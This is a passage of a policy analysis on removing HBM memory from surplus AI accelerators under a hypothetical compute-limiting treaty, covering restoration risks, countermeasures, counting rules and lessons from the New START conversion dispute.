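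Bonding failures could remove rebonding's advantage in arithmetic as well. If a fifth of new 950DT packages fail, each working one uses five stacks on average, including those lost in failed packages. Rebonding then keeps its advantage only if at least 87 per cent of stacks bond successfully, again assuming that the state discards any H100 on which a stack fails to bond.

The total gain would be modest. If no stacks were lost, 1.5 million could restore 300,000 H100s or go into 375,000 new 950DTs, which do as much arithmetic as about 190,000 H100s. Rebonding would therefore add the equivalent of about 110,000 H100s over using the stacks in 950DTs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's to 23 million.

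The main argument that rebonding would matter little for China is that it saves processors, while China is much shorter of memory than of processors. Reuters reports that Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial sources, and that Huawei and three other companies have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs have risen.

By a rough calculation, matching the arithmetic of a million H100s would take about two million chips from Huawei's 950 series. Each chip has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres, and about 140 of these dies fit on a wafer. If 35 per cent of them work, which is what Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate implies for a die of this size, Huawei would need about 82,000 wafers to get four million working dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced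 wafers a month in 2026. At that rate, SMIC could make the logic dies in about six weeks if it made nothing else, or in four months with a third of its capacity. But two million 950DTs would also need eight million HBM stacks, which is more than five years of Chinese production at the 2026 rate.

Putting one stack on each H100 changes the comparison, because 1.5 million stacks would then be enough for 1.5 million chips. China has another way to get chips that use little HBM. Huawei's 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT but uses slower memory, probably close to the LPDDR in phones. Its bandwidth is still 1.6 TB/s, more than twice that of a one-stack H100. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026. But a million one-stack H100s would do as much arithmetic as two million 950PRs, which Huawei would need more than two and a half years to ship at that rate.

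### If processors are scarce instead

The argument that rebonding adds little depends on China continuing to make logic dies. An agreement strict enough to strip memory from existing accelerators would probably limit new ones too, perhaps by closing or monitoring the factories that make advanced processors. A cheating state would then struggle to get new logic dies, and its stripped chips might be its largest supply. A million H100s can do more arithmetic than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

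Memory might be easier to get in that situation, because the world would still need ordinary DRAM for phones and servers. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to be processing about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with less than a tenth of them for HBM. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's capacity. When they wrote, CXMT did not yet have the equipment to convert its ordinary lines, so how soon China could reach that output would probably depend on how long the equipment took to install.

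Processor quality also matters. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main constraint to start shifting from HBM supply to chip performance by 2028, and the first Ascend to come close to a B200 is due only at the end of that year. A B200-type GPU does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100 and has eight stacks, so it does more than twice as much arithmetic per stack as a 950DT. Stripped B200s would therefore be the most valuable chips to restore, but also among the hardest.

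China's own surplus would include many Ascends. These should be easier to restore than Nvidia's chips, because Huawei has the design files, can sign the firmware and already works with the plants that package them. As long as SMIC can make new dies, Huawei would gain little by restoring old Ascends, since a restored Ascend needs as much memory as a new one. If SMIC's advanced lines were closed, restoring old Ascends would probably be the quickest way for China to get working accelerators again.

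## Ways to make removal harder to reverse

Governments that agree to remove HBM from surplus chips must also decide what to do with the removed stacks, the landing sites where the stacks were attached, and the memory interface (the circuits in the logic die that exchange data with HBM). A cheating state could restore a chip by bonding memory to the old sites or by moving the logic die to a new interposer, and only one of the measures below blocks both methods.

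| Measure | Bonding to the old sites | Moving to a new interposer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the stacks under seal | Possible if the state seizes them | Possible if the state seizes them | Guarding them for years |
| Destroy the stacks | Possible with other memory | Possible with other memory | Up to $20,000 of memory per H100 |
| Ruin the landing sites | Blocked | Possible | More broken processors |
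| Damage the memory interface | Blocked | Blocked | Untested and hard to inspect |

### Destroying or storing the stacks

Milling destroys the stacks, so a factory can choose whether to destroy them only if it removes them whole. At the Shenzhen price of $4,000 each, the stacks from a million H100s would be worth $20 billion. The loss from destroying them would be smaller, because that price is for a newer type of memory, some stacks would not survive removal, and an agreement that limited accelerators would reduce the legal demand for HBM.

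The main reason to keep the stacks is that a government may be more willing to remove the memory from its chips if it could restore them after the agreement collapsed. But a sealed store on its own territory would let it skip the years it might otherwise need to make new memory, so a store in a third country would be safer.

The store would be a tempting target for thieves wherever it was. An HBM4-sized stack has a volume of about 0.11 cubic centimetres, so five million of them would take up about half a cubic metre without packaging. A tenth of them, enough for 100,000 H100s, would fit in the boot of a car. Inspectors would probably have to power up a sample and read the serial numbers to check that nobody had replaced working stacks with dead ones.

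Destroying the stacks avoids these problems, but it helps only if the state can't easily get other memory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make other memory harder to get, because inspectors would monitor HBM factories and packaging plants as well as the factories that make logic dies.

### Ruining the landing sites

The gentlest way to obstruct a landing site is to leave the bottom of the milled stack glued over it. A factory could go further and mill through the pads, but the state might rebuild them by etching and plating, as IBM's patent describes for separate parts. Cutting the wires that run from the site to the logic die would be more effective, though on an H100 it could crack the interposer under the logic die or cause a short circuit.

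Even if the site is completely ruined, a state can still move the logic die to a new interposer. Ruining the site forces the state to use this harder method. That matters most when memory is plentiful, because a state that needs three years to make enough HBM can spend that time learning to move the dies.

For most chips, the remnant alone probably makes removal hard enough to reverse. Cutting the wires as well would break more processors, and a state with good packaging plants could still work around the cuts.

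### Damaging the memory interface

Disabling the logic die's memory interface would make removal harder to reverse, because the die couldn't use HBM even if someone attached it correctly with a new interposer. Published treaty proposals don't seem to consider this step, and no one has publicly tested it on an accelerator.

An operator might be able to disable the processor's memory interface by sending a damaging voltage through the landing-site pads, but clearing the pads first puts the processor at more risk than leaving a remnant on them. An infrared laser might reach the interface's circuits through the back of the die, since silicon is transparent to some infrared light. Nvidia might also be able to disable the interface by setting fuses, but Kate's work on the CMP 170HX mining card shows that people can sometimes bypass such fuses.

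The processor could easily be damaged too. The interface is close to the level-2 cache, which a stripped chip depends on, and a short circuit there could stop the whole chip from starting. Inspectors would also have trouble confirming the damage, because a disabled interface may look the same as a working one. They could ask engineers from the rival country to choose some treated chips at random and try to make the memory work again.

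This would be the strongest protection if it worked, but it leaves the chip's other links in place. A state might still supply data over NVLink from memory outside the package, so an agreement would have to deal with that connection separately.

### How the rules would count a stripped chip

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for any group of linked chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of either computing capacity or accelerator memory. The memory limit is 1,280 GB, or 16 times the 80 GB on an H100. The draft calculates computing capacity from each chip's peak arithmetic speed and the bit length of the numbers it multiplies, so memory does not affect that figure.

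A stripped H100 therefore counts as zero by memory and as a full H100 by computing capacity. Exceeding either limit triggers monitoring, so 17 stripped H100s would need to be monitored, just like 17 intact ones. A country might argue that stripped chips should count for less because the draft refers to "effective" computing capacity, but the formula doesn't include such an adjustment.

Either measure would cause problems on its own. If only memory counted, a country could link 100,000 stripped H100s without any monitoring, although together they might pretrain a large model. If only computing capacity counted, a country would gain nothing by stripping its chips.

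Under a compromise suggested by the draft's own reasoning, each stripped H100 would count as a fraction of an intact one. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because that many H100s, working at half their peak speed, would need two years to reach the amount of training the draft prohibits. A stripped H100 on PCIe can reach at most about 11 per cent of its peak, so about 70 would be needed to train as fast (16 × 50 ÷ 11.4), and each would count as a little under a quarter of an H100. If the stripped chips kept their NVLink connections, they could reach up to about 32 per cent of peak, and 25 would be enough.

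These fractions depend on how good the software becomes, so the treaty's technical body would need the power to revise them. It may be simpler to count stripped chips in full when deciding what to monitor, and give credit for stripping only in a country's total allowance. The chips would then stay on the register of monitored hardware, which each country has to update every 90 days, and inspectors could notice if memory reappeared.

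### The New START dispute

The closest precedent in arms control is probably New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including those not deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Either side could meet the limit by destroying launchers and bombers or converting them to other uses.

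The US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, *New START ABA*, explains both options, elimination and conversion. To eliminate a bomber, a country had to cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two. The cut had to be somewhere "obviously not an assembly joint", and the pieces had to stay visible to satellites for 60 days. To convert a bomber or launcher, a country only had to make it unable to use nuclear weapons, in a way the other side could confirm. The converted item then stopped counting towards the limit.

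The standard for eliminating bombers calls for cuts away from the joints where the factory assembled the parts. Melting off an HBM stack would not meet that standard, because it separates the stack at such a joint. Milling comes closer because it cuts through the stack itself.

The United States used the conversion option for 56 Trident missile tubes, four on each of 14 submarines, and for 41 B-52H bombers. Together these were about 12 per cent of the treaty's limit of 800. According to *New START controversies* (2018), an independent analysis, the United States removed the gas generators that push the missiles out of the tubes and bolted the covers shut. According to a Russian letter of complaint quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, it converted the bombers by removing a switch and a connection box needed for nuclear weapons,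 fitting a blocking plate and capping the wiring.

Russia objected publicly in February 2018, when its foreign ministry said it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers had become unfit for nuclear weapons, according to TASS's *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov later told a journal that the United States might be able to return up to 2,000 warheads to the converted weapons, and that Russia could not verify that the changes were irreversible, Interfax reported. He also accused the United States of stonewalling requests for a way to check, according to MPR News' *Russian official another nuclear pact with U.S. in trouble* (2019).

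According to *New START controversies*, the US replied that the treaty did not explicitly require conversions to be irreversible. While the treaty was in force, Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes still couldn't launch missiles. The US government took a similar view in its analysis, written before the dispute. It described the rules as giving both sides "considerable flexibility" and said that a country did not have to delay a new conversion method because the other side had questions about it.

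*New START controversies* at first sided mostly with Russia on the missile tubes. Its author became less sure after finding that the treaty's protocol let a country choose from several methods. The country could make the tube too small for a missile, but it could also remove launch equipment instead. If a method was ambiguous, the treaty required a demonstration, but the demonstration did not have to convince the other side. The author believes the rules were loose partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under an earlier treaty.

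Russia was right that the bomber conversions were reversible. The US Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 B-52s would cost $4.5 million, or $150,000 each (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Russia's figure of 41 aircraft probably includes bombers in storage. An Air Force official called the work "relatively easy" and expected it to be finished by 2029.

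The US argument about inspections had a weakness too, because it depended on the treaty continuing. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026). The Air Force then told TWZ that it could make every B-52 nuclear-capable if the president ordered it.

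There is less evidence about the missile tubes. A congressional commission recommended in 2023 that the United States plan to open missile tubes on its submarines, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reports that the Navy began putting more missiles on some submarines after the treaty expired, but does not mention whether the added missiles went into converted tubes.

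An agreement on HBM could avoid much of this argument by stating how hard a stripped chip must be to restore and listing the approved ways to strip it. Each side should try to restore sample chips stripped that way before it approves a method. Each chip should still count in full under the agreement until the other side has confirmed the result.

### Where the comparison fails

The United States needed only fairly simple parts to restore a B-52, and the treaty did not make them scarce. A state restoring an H100 needs five HBM stacks and a packaging line, and inspectors could monitor the supply of both. In this respect, a stripped chip could be much harder to restore than a converted bomber.

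Chips would be harder to inspect, however. The dispute involved 97 launchers and bombers, all of them large and most of them at known bases. An agreement on AI chips might cover millions of small objects that are easy to move.

The converted weapons also kept most of their intended value. A B-52 without nuclear equipment can still fly conventional missions, and a submarine with four closed tubes still has 20 others. A stripped H100 loses most of its value for everyday AI work but may keep enough arithmetic speed to help pretrain a model. Under New START, a bomber could be classed as either nuclear or non-nuclear, but the parties to a chip agreement would have to decide how much remaining capability is acceptable.

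### The case for destroying the chips

Shredding a chip blocks both ways of restoring it and leaves nothing for inspectors to check later. It also needs no special firmware, no store of memory and no new rule for counting. The extra steps that make stripping harder to reverse add work and break more processors, so they gradually remove the reasons to strip a chip instead of shredding it.

Scher and colleagues would keep the hardware despite the shorter warning time, because they expect inspections and a willingness to enforce the agreement to be enough. But that reasoning supports monitoring intact chips at least as much as it supports removing their memory.

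The best argument for stripping is that the chips keep some civilian uses, such as image recognition and some simulations. For generating text, though, a country would do better to keep far fewer chips intact. HBM is 52 times as fast as PCIe, so 2,000 intact H100s could generate about as much text as 100,000 stripped ones.

Stripping the memory would limit pretraining much less than text generation, since 100,000 stripped chips might do as much pretraining as nearly 30,000 intact ones. If a country wants AI mainly to generate text, destroying 98,000 of its 100,000 H100s and keeping 2,000 under inspection would therefore be safer than stripping them all.

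Stripping makes more sense for work that fits in the chip's own memory, because 100,000 stripped chips could do up to 50 times as much of it as 2,000 intact ones. There is no public estimate of how much of this work exists, or how much of it could run as cheaply on ordinary processors that an AI agreement would not restrict.
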